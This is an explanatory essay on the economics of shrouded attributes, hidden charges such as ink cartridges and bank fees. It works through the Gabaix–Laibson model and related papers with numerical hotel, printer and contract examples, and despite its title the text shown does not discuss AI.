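# Shrouded Attributes: How Hidden Costs Survive Competition, in Consumer Markets and in AI Plans

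## What is a shrouded attribute, and why was competition expected to expose it?

A shrouded attribute is a price, cost or drawback of a product that the seller hides from buyers although revealing it would cost almost nothing. The definition comes from Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), an early paper in behavioural industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies firms whose customers make predictable mistakes. Hidden charges are harder to explain among competing firms than under a monopoly, because any rival could point them out and, one would think, take the customers.

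The home printer is the standard example. Manufacturers advertise the low price of an ink-jet printer and say little about the patented cartridges, which cost about ten times as much as the printer over its life. Gabaix and Laibson quote a figure from the economist Robert Hall that only 3 percent of owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Shoppers could find the cost on Hewlett-Packard's website through a complicated series of links, but it took more clicks to reach from the printer's page than any other information about the printer. In Consumer Reports' annual printer survey, the cost of replacing ink or toner is the most common complaint, affecting the owners of one printer in five.

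Bank accounts follow the same pattern. Banks advertise the account but leave out the fees for bouncing a cheque, using a cash machine or letting the balance fall below a minimum. When a UK Treasury survey asked customers how accurately they felt they knew the charges for services on their own account, about half answered "Not at all". Gabaix and Laibson take this result from Don Cruickshank's review of British banking for the government. The review also judged competition in personal banking ineffective, according to CMS Law-Now's *Cruickshank report on UK banking results in reference to Competition Commission* (2000), so the British figure could partly reflect weak competition. Printers are a clearer example of hidden costs surviving competition, because several manufacturers compete hard on the price of the machine.

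### Terms

The base good is the main thing a customer buys, such as a printer or a bank account, and the headline price is the price that buyers see and compare. Two kinds of shrouded charge are added to the headline price. An add-on is an extra with its own price that a buyer who knows about it in advance can avoid with some effort. For example, she can print in draft mode to use less ink, or keep enough money in the account to avoid the minimum-balance fee. A surcharge is a hidden charge that she cannot avoid once she has bought the base good, such as a compulsory cleaning fee on a holiday flat.

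A naive buyer (Gabaix and Laibson write "myopic") leaves the hidden cost out of the comparison unless someone points it out. A sophisticated buyer expects the cost and takes it into account, even if she doesn't know the exact figure. For example, a shopper who has no idea what a cartridge costs, but assumes the worst and plans to print little, is sophisticated, yet she would still be among the 97 percent who could not state the cost of printing. The survey figures therefore measure how many buyers didn't know the price, but not how many were naive.

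Marginal cost is what a firm spends to supply one more unit. For a printer, it includes parts and labour but not the factory or the research, which the firm must pay for anyway. In the textbook account, competition pushes prices down towards marginal cost because a rival can undercut a firm that charges much more. An equilibrium is a state of the market in which no participant can do better by changing course alone. It need not be fair or efficient. In a deceptive equilibrium, every firm hides its extra charges and none would gain by revealing them, which means telling buyers about rivals' hidden charges as well as its own.

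### Hiding, lying and costs that are hard to explain

A seller can hide an attribute without saying anything false. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a diamond that weighs one ounce. Its seller is truthful if he says nothing or says that it weighs at least half an ounce, but he lies if he says that it weighs two ounces. A law against fraud prohibits the lie, but only a law that requires disclosure prohibits the silence. Grossman assumes that sellers do not lie, because a buyer can check the weight after the sale and a seller can guarantee it in writing. A seller who refused to give the guarantee would be in the same position as one who had said nothing.

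A cost is not a shrouded attribute if sellers leave it out because it is too hard to explain. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to give a patient the equivalent of four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. Such sellers can more easily convey much the same information by offering a warranty or a fee that depends on the result. For borderline cases, Gabaix and Laibson propose that a hidden fact is easy enough to communicate to count as shrouded if sellers who faced only rational buyers would reveal it. The price of a printed page clearly meets this test, but the lifetime cost of servicing a large photocopier may not, because it depends on how often the machine breaks down, what an idle day costs the customer and what the manufacturer decides to charge years later.

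A firm can also charge a high price for an extra without hiding it. In *The Economics of Customer Lock-In and Market Power in Services*, Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz (1993) modelled manufacturers who service their own equipment and sell to buyers with full information and perfect foresight. Service prices still stayed above cost, because an owner who has trained staff and written software for one brand finds it costly to switch. This could explain why cartridges are expensive, but not why a manufacturer would go out of its way to hide their price.

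### Unravelling: what a distrustful buyer does to silence

Before 2006, economists had two good reasons to think this kind of hiding could not last. The older one is based on what buyers conclude when a seller says nothing.

Suppose makers A, B and C sell printers that differ only in the cost of ink over the printer's life, which is $60 for A's, $120 for B's and $180 for C's. Each maker has one printer to sell, there are plenty of buyers, and a buyer will pay $300 minus what she expects to spend on ink. Buyers know the three ink costs but not which printer has which. Each maker can stay silent or prove its printer's ink cost for free.

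| Makers still silent | Ink cost buyers expect from a silent maker | Price a silent maker gets | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $120 | $180 | A, which gets $240 |
| B and C | $150 | $150 | B, which gets $180 |
| C | $180 | $120 | Nobody: C gets $120 either way |

It is not an equilibrium for every maker to stay silent, because A loses $60 if buyers assume it is average. Once A discloses, the average among the silent makers is worse, so B has the same reason to disclose. C can stay silent, but buyers can now infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

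Grossman thought the point was fairly obvious for competing sellers. His contribution was to show that it also holds for a monopolist who deals with the buyer only once. Suppose the monopolist sells apples in closed boxes that can hold anything from none to 100, and the buyer knows that the seller knows the number. If the label is blank, she should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", she should conclude that there are six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller knows she will offer only the lowest price consistent with the label, so he writes the highest number that is true.

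Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Since the salesman can always disclose everything, he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an opinion at least as high as the full facts would. But if the buyer understands his motives, her estimate after a given report equals the average truth across all the cases in which she hears that report. Since her estimate is never below the truth in any of those cases, it must equal the truth in all of them. In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores whatever she hears and the salesman tells her nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside because a buyer offered a precise and reliable fact would have no reason to disregard it.

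Milgrom also considered buyers who can't take in everything. If there are ten facts and the buyer can absorb only three, then in equilibrium the salesman reports the three most favourable. The buyer is generally not fooled, because she assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of the three she heard. But seven facts still go unreported because her attention is limited, even though nobody is naive and disclosure is free.

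This argument depends on buyers being sceptical. A sceptical buyer must know that there is a fact to disclose, that the seller knows it, and that he has withheld it. Milgrom states explicitly that his buyer can detect any withholding. A naive buyer doesn't think about the cost of ink at all. If all the buyers in the table were naive, each would pay $300 for any of the three printers. Maker A has the cheapest ink, but disclosing what its ink costs buyers would still lower the price it could charge from $300 to $240, so disclosure would never start. Experiments and field data are needed to show how many real buyers distrust silence.

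### Shapiro's argument: a rival can profit by teaching

The later reason for optimism requires only that someone can profit by informing buyers, even if buyers are not suspicious from the start. It came from an antitrust case against Kodak, which had restricted the supply of spare parts for its copiers and micrographic equipment and so shut out independent repair firms that charged less. Kodak argued that it could not overcharge for service, because buyers would count the cost of service when they chose a machine and go elsewhere. It answered the objection that buyers lacked the information by saying that competing manufacturers would supply it.

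The US Supreme Court declined in 1992 to accept this without evidence. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, lists reasons why a competitor might keep quiet. A manufacturer that warns buyers about Kodak's service prices must give up the chance to charge such prices itself. Kodak may respond by cutting its prices, which would wipe out the competitor's gain and leave both firms worse off. If there are few sellers, copying Kodak may be more profitable. If there are many, the informed customers spread across all the honest sellers, so the firm that paid to inform them gets only part of the benefit. Justice Scalia, dissenting with two colleagues, maintained that a rational buyer considers the cost of parts and service when making the purchase. He granted that some buyers, including the federal government, look only at the price of the hardware, but he saw no reason to build antitrust law around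 them.

Economists kept arguing about the decision for years, and *Aftermarket Monopolization* later reviewed the debate. Carl Shapiro contributed *Aftermarkets and Consumer Welfare* (1995). In a passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote, he argues that overpriced extras create waste, and that a firm that ends the waste can keep part of the saving.

Suppose, for example, that a printer costs $100 to make and a cartridge costs $10. The established firms sell the printer for $40 and cartridges for $30 each. At that price a household buys three cartridges, and the $60 that a firm earns on them exactly covers its loss on the printer. The household would value two more cartridges at $25 and $15, so it doesn't buy them at $30. They would have cost $20 to make and been worth $40 to the household, so the high price destroys $20 of value per household, which economists call a deadweight loss.

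Now a new firm charges $105 for the printer and $10 for a cartridge. Its printer looks expensive next to the others at $40, so it advertises the total cost of a printer with five cartridges, which is $155 from the new firm and $190 from any other. A household that switches spends $25 more than the $130 it spent before, but it gets two more cartridges, which it values at $40 in total, and comes out $15 ahead. The new firm earns $5, and the two together gain the $20 that the old pricing wasted. Shapiro concluded that manufacturers have "a direct incentive to eliminate even the small inefficiency" that comes from poorly informed buyers.

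This partly answers the Court's worry about lost service profits, because the newcomer recovers them in the price of the machine. It does less to answer the other objections. A second newcomer could sell the printer at $104 to households that the first had paid to inform, and the established firms could cut their cartridge prices the next day. If advertising is nearly free, even a small or brief gain may justify it, and many economists assumed that it would. Sarver (2024), in the lecture slides *Shrouded Attributes*, still introduces the subject with the natural guess that competing firms will educate each other's customers, then shows that it is wrong.

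Shapiro's argument requires that a household that learns from a newcomer what cartridges cost will then switch to the newcomer. The unravelling argument instead requires buyers to distrust a firm that doesn't disclose its costs. Later theories of hidden costs drop one assumption or the other. Gabaix and Laibson partly drop both. Some buyers in their model are naive, and a buyer who learns that the cartridges are overpriced may still choose the same firm's $40 printer and do her printing at the office.

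## Why does no rival reveal an avoidable charge?

Gabaix and Laibson use the example of a hotel to explain why rivals don't reveal avoidable charges. A room costs Hilton $100 a night to supply. A guest who hasn't planned ahead spends another $20 on extras such as parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity are assumed to cost the hotel nothing. If all guests are naive and compare only room prices, competition between hotels lowers the price of a room to $80, and the $20 from extras covers the loss on the room.

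Suppose a chain called Transparent warns travellers about the extras at other hotels and offers a room for $100 with extras free. Shapiro expected this strategy to succeed. But a guest who takes in the warning also learns how to avoid the extras at Hilton. She can bring a mobile phone, and take taxis instead of renting a car she would have to park. If she would pay $10 to avoid the inconvenience, a night at Hilton costs her $90 including that $10, still less than the $100 at Transparent. So she stays at Hilton, which now loses $20 on her, and Transparent gains nothing from warning her.

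To win her, Transparent would have to charge less than $90 for the room and extras together, which cost $100 to supply. A buyer who has learned about hidden costs is worth less to the firm that taught her, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing. They see the same problem in mutual funds. If a fund company explained to an investor that picking stocks doesn't work and that she should look at fees instead, she would move her money to an index fund, which earns fund companies relatively little.

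### The model

The full model allows for a mixture of naive and sophisticated buyers. Several firms sell the same base good and the same add-on, and events unfold in three steps:

1. Each firm sets a base price p and an add-on price p̂, and decides whether to hide or reveal the add-on price. Revealing is free.
2. Buyers choose a firm. A buyer who is aware of the add-on can also make an effort, at a cost to her of e, so that she won't need it.
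3. Buyers see the add-on price. Those who made the effort do without the add-on, and everyone else buys it.

A share α of buyers is naive, and the rest are sophisticated. If any firm reveals its add-on price, a fraction λ of the naive buyers notice and then behave like sophisticated buyers towards every firm, including those that still hide their prices. The fraction λ can be small but must be above zero.

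The most a firm can charge for the add-on is p̄, which is $20 at the hotel. The limit could come from a legal cap, from customers who would complain or leave, or from what it would cost them to avoid the add-on at the last minute. Avoiding it in advance costs e, which is less than p̄.

A low add-on price that nobody sees attracts no customers, so a firm that hides its price will charge p̄. Sophisticated buyers infer this and make the effort to avoid the add-on. They are as distrustful as the buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, but they still buy the base good, so the firm loses only the add-on sale.

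The last quantity, μ, measures how weak competition is. Buyers have preferences among firms, so a firm that raises its price slightly loses only some of its customers. Let D(x) be the share of buyers a firm attracts when its offer looks x dollars better than its rivals' offers. Then μ = D(0)/D′(0), which is the firm's market share when all offers look equal, divided by the rate at which that share grows as its offer improves. In equilibrium, μ equals the profit per customer. If buyers regard the firms as interchangeable, μ is zero.

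Under Gabaix and Laibson's first proposition, hiding is an equilibrium when α > e/p̄, and revealing is an equilibrium when α < e/p̄. If the base good costs c to supply and the add-on costs nothing, the prices are as follows.

| | Hiding (α above e/p̄) | Revealing (α below e/p̄) |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | c − αp̄ + μ | c − e + μ |
| Add-on price | p̄ | e |
| Who buys the add-on | Naive buyers only | Everyone |

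The threshold comes from comparing two ways of selling the add-on. A firm can charge e, the most an informed buyer will pay, and sell the add-on to everyone, earning e per customer. Or it can charge p̄ and sell only to naive buyers, earning αp̄ per customer on average. The second option earns more if α is greater than e/p̄. It also gives the firm a reason to hide the price, because a naive buyer who learns it stops buying the add-on.

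In both cases, competition lowers the base price by exactly what the add-on earns. Profit per customer is therefore μ whether firms hide or reveal the charge, so hiding it can raise profits permanently only if something stops the base price from falling that far.

A charge that is cheap to avoid is safer to hide, because a guest who learns about it has less reason to switch to a transparent hotel. If guests could avoid the hotel's extras for $4 instead of $10, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and hotels would keep hiding the extras even if only a quarter of guests were naive. The threshold also falls when the add-on costs something to supply. Sarver gives it as (e − ĉ)/(p̄ − ĉ), where ĉ is the cost of supplying the add-on. If avoiding the extras still costs guests $10 but supplying them costs the hotel $4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

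### Why each deviation fails

Suppose that 60 percent of guests are naive and that guests regard the hotels as interchangeable, so μ is zero. The naive share exceeds the threshold of 10/20, or 0.5, so hiding is an equilibrium. A room costs $100 − 0.6 × $20 = $88. Naive guests pay $108 with the extras. Sophisticated guests pay $88 and avoid the extras through effort equivalent to $10, for a total burden of $98. On average, a hotel takes in $100 per guest, which equals its cost.

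A hotel that keeps hiding its charge for extras can't earn more by changing its prices. If it cuts the price of its extras, nobody notices before booking. Sophisticated guests still expect to be charged $20 and avoid the extras, so the hotel only earns less from naive guests. If it raises the room price above $88, it loses all its guests, and if it lowers the room price, it loses money overall. The hotel would like to turn away sophisticated guests, since each costs it $12, but it can't tell them apart from naive guests when they book, and any room price that drives them away drives away naive guests too.

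Suppose instead that the hotel reveals and charges no more than $10 for its extras, so that informed guests will buy them. It should charge exactly $10. If it charged $8, it could raise the extras by $2 and lower the room by $2. Informed guests would pay the same total, and naive guests who missed the announcement would see a cheaper room. But the hotel can charge at most $88 for the room if it is to attract guests from rivals. It then takes in at most $98 per guest and loses at least $2.

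The hotel could also reveal the charge and keep it at $20. It would then have the same customers as before, but fewer of them would be naive. If half of the naive guests noticed the announcement and stopped buying the extras, only 30 percent of all guests would still buy them, and the hotel's revenue would fall to $88 + 0.3 × $20 = $94 per guest.

Now suppose that only 40 percent of guests are naive. If hotels hid the charge for extras, the room would have to cost $92, and a sophisticated guest would bear $102 in total. A rival could reveal the charge, price the room slightly under $92 and extras at $9, and make almost $1 on each guest. Informed guests would save about $1 by switching, and naive guests who compared only room prices would find its rooms the cheapest. In equilibrium, hotels therefore reveal the charge, price the room at $90 and extras at $10, and everyone pays $100. No hotel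 gains by raising the price of extras to $20, because at most 40 percent of guests would buy them, which would bring in at most $8 per guest instead of $10.

| Share naive | Room | Extras | Naive guest pays | Sophisticated guest bears | Waste per guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $20 | $100 | (no such guests) | $0 |
| 75% | $85 | $20 | $105 | $95 | $2.50 |
| 60% | $88 | $20 | $108 | $98 | $4 |
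| 40% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The threshold doesn't depend on μ, so if guests cared less about which hotel they stayed in, hotels would earn less on each room but would have no new reason to reveal. Competition matters more if revealing is expensive. Suppose 40 percent of guests are naive, there are ten hotels, and an advertising campaign costs $0.50 for every guest in the market. A hotel that could win the whole market would still gain by revealing, because the campaign would cost $0.50 per customer and bring in $2 more from each. If guests were so loyal that the hotel kept only its usual tenth of the market, the campaign would cost $5 per customer, and the hotel would stay quiet.

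### Who pays, and what is wasted

Naive buyers subsidise sophisticated ones. When 60 percent of guests are naive, each naive guest pays $8 more than it costs to serve her, and each sophisticated guest pays $12 less. The sophisticated guest loses $10 of that $12 in inconvenience, so she is only $2 better off than if all hotels priced rooms and extras at cost. Averaged over all guests, naive guests overpay by $4.80, of which $4 is lost to wasted effort and only $0.80 benefits sophisticated guests.

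In Gabaix and Laibson's second proposition, the social loss from hiding is (1 − α)e, the share of sophisticated buyers times the effort each makes to avoid something that costs nothing to supply. If everyone is naive, the waste is zero, because everyone buys the extras and gets the money back through a cheaper room. The waste grows as more buyers become sophisticated, until α falls to the threshold and firms start to reveal. In this model, sophisticated buyers cause the inefficiency, although naive buyers are worse off than they are by p̄ − e, or $10 at the hotel.

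Credit cards are a real example of the cross-subsidy. Chase offered customers a 0 percent rate on debt they transferred from other cards. The small print let the bank apply payments to that debt first, so a customer who also used the card for shopping could pay a high rate on her purchases until she had cleared the whole transferred balance. A sophisticated customer could transfer her debt, never buy anything with the card, and get a free loan. The bank could afford the offer because other customers paid interest on their purchases.

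Naive buyers are unlikely to demand reform. Sarver, citing a survey by the economist Botond Kőszegi, notes that nobody believes herself to be naive, so everyone thinks she benefits from the redistribution.

Teaching some naive buyers can make matters worse for the others. *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (Kosfeld and Schüwer, 2011) adds to the model a regulator who educates some buyers before firms set their prices. Suppose a campaign reduces the share of naive hotel guests from 75 to 60 percent. Each newly taught guest bears $98 instead of $105. But the room price rises by $3, which leaves everyone else worse off, including the guests who were already sophisticated, and the waste per guest rises from $2.50 to $4. Firms are certain to stop hiding the charge only if the campaign brings the naive share below 50 percent. Gabaix and Laibson were wary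 of regulatory remedies, from compulsory disclosure to price caps.

Kosfeld and Schüwer also relaxed the assumption that firms can't tell the two kinds of buyer apart. A bank may know whether a customer has a degree in finance. It can then advertise a cheap investment fund to customers who seem sophisticated and say nothing about fees to the rest. Suppose hotels could sort guests this way and classified 70 percent of each type correctly. Kosfeld and Schüwer's formulas then imply that hotels would make special offers when between 30 and 70 percent of guests were naive. At 60 percent, the room would cost $87, and the waste would fall from $4 to $1.20 per guest, because most sophisticated guests would now buy extras for $10 instead of avoiding them. A naive guest classified correctly would still pay $107. Better information about customers thus removes much of the waste but little of the overcharging.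 In the published version, *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* (2017), Kosfeld and Schüwer conclude that educating retail banking customers is more likely to lead banks to discriminate in this way than to disclose all their prices.

### A second equilibrium, and charges that nobody can avoid

Revealing prices may be an equilibrium even when hiding them is one too. Suppose again that 60 percent of guests are naive, but that all the hotels already reveal their prices and half of the naive guests have noticed, which leaves 30 percent of guests naive. A hotel that stopped advertising its prices couldn't make the guests who had noticed forget what they had learned. If it charged $20 for extras, it would earn 0.3 × $20 = $6 per guest on extras instead of $10. So the hotels go on charging $90 for the room and $10 for extras, and no guest wastes effort.

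Both equilibria exist when α is above e/p̄ but (1 − λ)α, the share of buyers who remain naive after firms reveal, is below it. For these hotels, that requires announcements to reach more than one naive guest in six. If they reach fewer and cost even a little to make, hiding is the only symmetric equilibrium. Where both are possible, the model does not determine which will arise. Hotels can keep hiding the charge because the first to reveal it would lose $2 on every guest, although none would want to hide it again once all had revealed it.

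The result is different for a surcharge. Suppose the $20 is a compulsory cleaning fee. In equilibrium, hotels charge $80 for the room and hide the fee, whatever the share of naive guests, as long as an announcement would not reach all of them. Everyone pays $100, so there is no cross-subsidy and no wasted effort. There is no curse of debiasing either, because a guest who learns about the fee still has to pay it.

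A rival still gains nothing by revealing the fee. If it charged $100 with no fee, informed guests would see the same total as everywhere else, and uninformed guests would prefer a room that seemed to cost $80. If it revealed the fee without changing its prices, it would neither gain nor lose, so even a tiny advertising cost would deter it. Hiding the fee looks harmless here only because the model assumes that everyone buys from one firm or another. Some guests who stay for $80 plus a fee might have stayed home if they had known the total was $100.

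### When buyers choose how much of the add-on to use

A hotel guest in the basic model either buys the extras or doesn't. The owner of a printer can buy more or fewer cartridges, and high prices then create the deadweight loss that Shapiro thought a rival could turn into profit. Gabaix and Laibson allow for this in their fourth proposition, which assumes that revealing informs every naive buyer. They define a debiasing ratio:

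B = (cross-subsidy from naive to sophisticated buyers) ÷ (surplus lost on each sophisticated buyer because the add-on costs too much)

Hiding is an equilibrium if and only if the ratio B is at least 1. B's numerator, α(p̂ − ĉ)(q_M − q_S), measures how much a sophisticated buyer gains by staying with a firm that hides. Its denominator measures the value a transparent firm could create for that buyer by selling the add-on at cost. Here p̂ is the add-on price that earns the most from the hiding firm's existing customers, and q_M and q_S are the quantities that a naive and a sophisticated buyer purchase at that price. A transparent firm can do no better than pricing the add-on at cost, since it faces only informed buyers and makes its profit on the base good.

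In the last section's printer example, every household bought the same number of cartridges whether or not it had thought about their price, so q_M and q_S were equal. There was no cross-subsidy, so B was zero and the newcomer succeeded.

Suppose instead that 60 percent of households are naive and buy five cartridges each. A cartridge costs $10 to make and sells for $30, the most anyone would pay. A sophisticated household arranges to print at the office and buys only one. It would buy four more at $18 or less, which is all each extra cartridge is worth to it when it can use the office printer. Firms then earn $20 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) = $68 per household on cartridges, and competition brings the price of the $100 printer down to $32.

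The cross-subsidy is now 0.6 × $20 × 4 = $48. The lost surplus is the $8 gain on each of the four cartridges that the sophisticated household doesn't buy, or $32. So B is 1.5, and hiding survives. A newcomer that charged $100 for a printer and $10 per cartridge would not attract sophisticated households. Each would spend $150 there on a printer and five cartridges, instead of $62 on a printer and one cartridge. It would pay $88 more for four extra cartridges that are worth $72 to it. If only 30 percent of households were naive, B would be 0.75, and sophisticated households would switch to the newcomer.

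For the hotel, B is αp̄/e, which is 1.2 when 60 percent of guests are naive and 0.8 when 40 percent are. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that economists estimate B in different markets and check whether firms hide more where it is high. B can also vary among the charges for a single product, so a firm may advertise one charge and hide another. But estimating B would require knowing what each kind of buyer does at the current price, and what a sophisticated buyer would do if the add-on were sold at cost.

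The curse doesn't depend on prices being secret. Gabaix and Laibson describe a variant in which anyone can look up the add-on price for free, but naive buyers never think to do so. In the basic model, firms still hide the add-on price under the same condition. In the version with variable quantities, firms charge somewhat less for the add-on, because a lower price now attracts sophisticated buyers who check it.

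### Learning, and why new charges replace old ones

A bank customer who has paid the same fee several times may start to avoid it. Gabaix and Laibson's third proposition covers this case. Naive buyers pay the add-on price T_MM times before they learn, then make T_MS further choices as sophisticated buyers. Buyers who were sophisticated from the start make T_S choices. Hiding is an equilibrium if α is greater than

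(e/p̄) × max(T_S, T_MM + T_MS)/T_MM.

Suppose customers keep an account for twelve months. The bank charges $10 in any month when the balance falls below a minimum, and avoiding the fee takes $2.50 worth of trouble. If naive customers never learn about the fee, hiding it is stable as long as more than 25 percent of customers are naive. That threshold rises to 50 percent if they learn after six months, and to 100 percent if they learn after three, when the proposition no longer guarantees that hiding can last.

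Learning also makes the base good less of a bargain. Suppose 60 percent of customers are naive and learn to avoid the fees after six months, and the account costs the bank nothing to run. If the bank then collects an average of $36 in fees per customer, competition forces it to give that $36 back as a gift for opening the account. A sophisticated customer who takes the gift and spends $30 in effort avoiding fees for a year still comes out $6 ahead, so even a small gift can be enough to keep her at a bank with high fees.

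Credit card holders do seem to learn in this way. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson, 2013) followed customers through four million monthly statements. Paying a fee in one month reduced fee payments in the next by 40 percent, and monthly fee payments fell by 75 percent over the first four years of an account. The first figure is stronger evidence of learning, because the long decline could also occur if customers who paid many fees closed their accounts. But each month customers also forgot at least about 10 percent of what they had learned. At that rate, little more than a quarter of a lesson would remain after a year. Lower-income customers learned half as fast as higher-income ones and forgot twice as fast, so they would more often be among the naive buyers whose fees subsidize everyone else's cheap accounts.

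Gabaix and Laibson also remarked that people should learn faster when their mistakes do them more harm, and left the idea for others to develop. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) applies it to contracts aimed at people who misjudge their own future behaviour, such as a borrower who expects to repay early but later makes only the minimum payments. In the paper's model, a buyer works out her mistake if it would harm her more than the effort of thinking it through. A monopolist holds back somewhat, because a harsher contract would prompt more of its customers to work out what is wrong with it. Competing firms can't hold back, because a less exploitative contract would look worse to naive buyers and send them to a rival. Competition can therefore deepen the exploitation of those who remain naive. It may also leave fewer people naive, because more of them make the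 effort to protect themselves, though this could look as if firms had educated them.

Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to keep hiding charges even if buyers learn to avoid a particular fee. New naive buyers keep entering the market, and experienced ones forget or get distracted, especially when the amounts are small. Most importantly, firms invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that each add-on has a life cycle. Firms first hide it and charge a high price, then the share of naive buyers gradually declines, and eventually the price falls and firms stop hiding it. By then, they may have introduced another charge that buyers haven't learned to expect.

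It is less clear why a firm would pay to invent such a charge. Rivals can easily copy a new contract clause. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, once they have all done so, competition returns the extra revenue to customers and profit per customer goes back to μ. *Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) therefore examines markets in which firms can't return all of this revenue by lowering the prices that buyers see. There, firms often have more to gain by finding new ways to charge naive buyers than by improving their products, and the incentive stays strong even when rivals can copy the invention.

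## Why can hidden costs stay profitable, and why most safely on worse products?

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, competition returns hidden revenue to buyers, but some real sellers seem to keep much of it. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) cite a large German bank that took in €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions, probably well above the cost of serving each customer. They explain such profits with a price floor, a level below which firms cannot or do not want to cut the headline price.

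The hidden charge in their model is a surcharge, so the curse of debiasing does not apply, but a buyer who learns about the charge can decide not to buy at all.

Suppose a service contract costs $80 to supply, and the firm can collect a $70 surcharge from anyone who has signed. Without a floor on the headline price, firms would lower it to $10, collect the $70 later and break even. But if no firm will advertise the contract for less than $60, each customer pays $130 and the firm earns $50 on her. Every firm would like more of these customers, but it can't offer them a lower headline price, and they won't notice a lower surcharge unless the firm tells them that surcharges exist.

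### The Shrouding Condition

Revealing is free in the model and reaches every buyer. A firm prefers to hide if

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c,

where

- s is the firm's share of buyers when all offers look equally good,
- f is the price floor, which is also the headline price while firms hide,
- a is the largest surcharge a firm can collect,
- c is the cost of supplying one buyer,
- v is what the product is worth to a buyer, and
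- u is what she gets if she doesn't buy it.

Heidhues and colleagues call this the Shrouding Condition. The left side is a firm's profit from hiding surcharges, and the right side is the most it could earn by revealing them, both per buyer in the market. If the condition holds for every firm, there is an equilibrium in which all of them hide surcharges and make a profit. If it fails for even one firm, the surcharges are revealed.

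Suppose the contract is worth $100 to each buyer, who gets nothing if she doesn't buy. If two firms share the market equally and both hide the cost, each earns half of $50, or $25, per buyer in the market. A firm that reveals the cost would win every buyer but earn only $20 on each, because informed buyers won't pay more than $100 in total. Both firms therefore hide it. With three firms, hiding earns each only about $16.70 per buyer in the market, which is less than the $20 from revealing, so one of them will reveal.

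Normally a firm can take its rivals' customers by undercutting them by a dollar. Here a total price of $129 would attract nobody, because buyers who learn that this firm is the cheapest also learn that contracts cost more than twice the advertised price. The firm would have to cut the total by $30 before anyone would buy. If the surcharge were only $35, the total would be $95, and buyers who knew this would still want the contract. A firm could then reveal the surcharge, charge a total of $94 and take the whole market. So in this model, hiding the surcharge stays profitable only if naive buyers end up worse off than if they had bought nothing.

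The smallest firm has the least to lose by revealing the surcharge. In this example, a firm reveals it if its share is below 40 percent, so two firms with 65 and 35 percent of the market couldn't keep it hidden. Once buyers know about the surcharge, firms compete on the total price, which falls to $80, and no firm makes a profit. A firm would earn the $20 by revealing while its rivals still hid the surcharge, so it would have less reason to reveal if it expected them to respond quickly.

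As with the hotels, there is also an equilibrium in which firms reveal their hidden costs. Heidhues and colleagues give it little weight where profitable hiding is also possible, because it disappears if revealing costs anything. Firms that compete on the total price make no profit, so they couldn't recover even a small advertising expense.

### Sophisticated buyers and wasteful products

Now suppose that 30 percent of buyers are sophisticated. They know about the surcharge but can't avoid it, and none of them will pay $130 for a contract worth $100. With two firms, each earns 0.7 × $25 = $17.50 by hiding the surcharge. A firm that reveals it and charges $100 attracts both groups of buyers and still earns $20. So even two firms can't keep hiding the surcharge unless sophisticated buyers make up no more than 20 percent of the market.

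The result changes if the contract is worth only $75. It is then socially wasteful, because it costs $80 to supply. A naive buyer still signs, because she sees a price of $60. She ends up paying $130 and loses $55, of which the firm gets $50 and the other $5 is waste. A firm that revealed the hidden cost could charge at most $75 in total, so it would lose $5 on every buyer. The right side of the Shrouding Condition is therefore negative, and hiding is stable regardless of how many firms compete. Sophisticated buyers don't change this, because no firm could make money by serving them.

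A possible example is the option adjustable-rate mortgage, which let borrowers pay less than the interest for a while, so their debt grew and their monthly payments later jumped, sometimes to more than double. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2012), in *The Market for Deceptive Products*, note that these loans made up 19 percent of Countrywide's lending in 2005, when it was the largest US mortgage lender. Countrywide reportedly earned a gross profit of 4 percent on them, compared with 2 percent on traditional government-insured loans. The loans suited borrowers who confidently expected their incomes to rise sharply, but Heidhues and colleagues think most people who took one had no such expectation. The higher margin is weaker evidence, since a lender would also want more profit on a riskier loan.

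### How a better product protects a worse one

An inferior product with hidden costs can survive even when every firm also sells a better one. Suppose the better one is a transparent contract that is worth $100 and costs $70 to supply, and competition brings its price down to $70. The contract with the surcharge is inferior because it costs $10 more to supply and is worth no more. Naive buyers still choose it, because they see a price of $60 rather than $70. Sophisticated buyers include the surcharge, so they compare $130 with $70 and choose the transparent contract.

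Sophisticated buyers no longer give firms a reason to cut or reveal the surcharge, because they now buy a different product, which is already priced at cost. If a firm revealed the surcharge to naive buyers, they would switch to that $70 contract too. To keep them on the inferior contract, the firm would have to lower its total price to $70, which is $10 less than the contract costs to supply. In the Shrouding Condition, the better contract raises u from $0 to $30, so the right side falls from $20 to −$10. Hiding the surcharge is then stable with any number of firms and any mix of buyers.

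A better contract can leave naive buyers worse off. With three firms and only the original contract, one firm reveals the hidden cost, and every buyer pays $80 for something worth $100, a gain of $20. Once the better contract is available, hiding the cost becomes stable. Sophisticated buyers then gain $30, while naive buyers lose $30.

This works only if the inferior product looks like the better deal at its headline price. If the transparent contract cost $50 to supply, naive buyers would see it priced at $50 and choose it. When firms can also add a hidden surcharge to the better product, hiding still survives if the inferior product is worth more to buyers before costs, because naive buyers then prefer it when both headline prices are at the floor. Heidhues and colleagues get the same result without a hidden price, when buyers overrate what the inferior product will do for them, as an investor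 might overrate a fund manager's skill.

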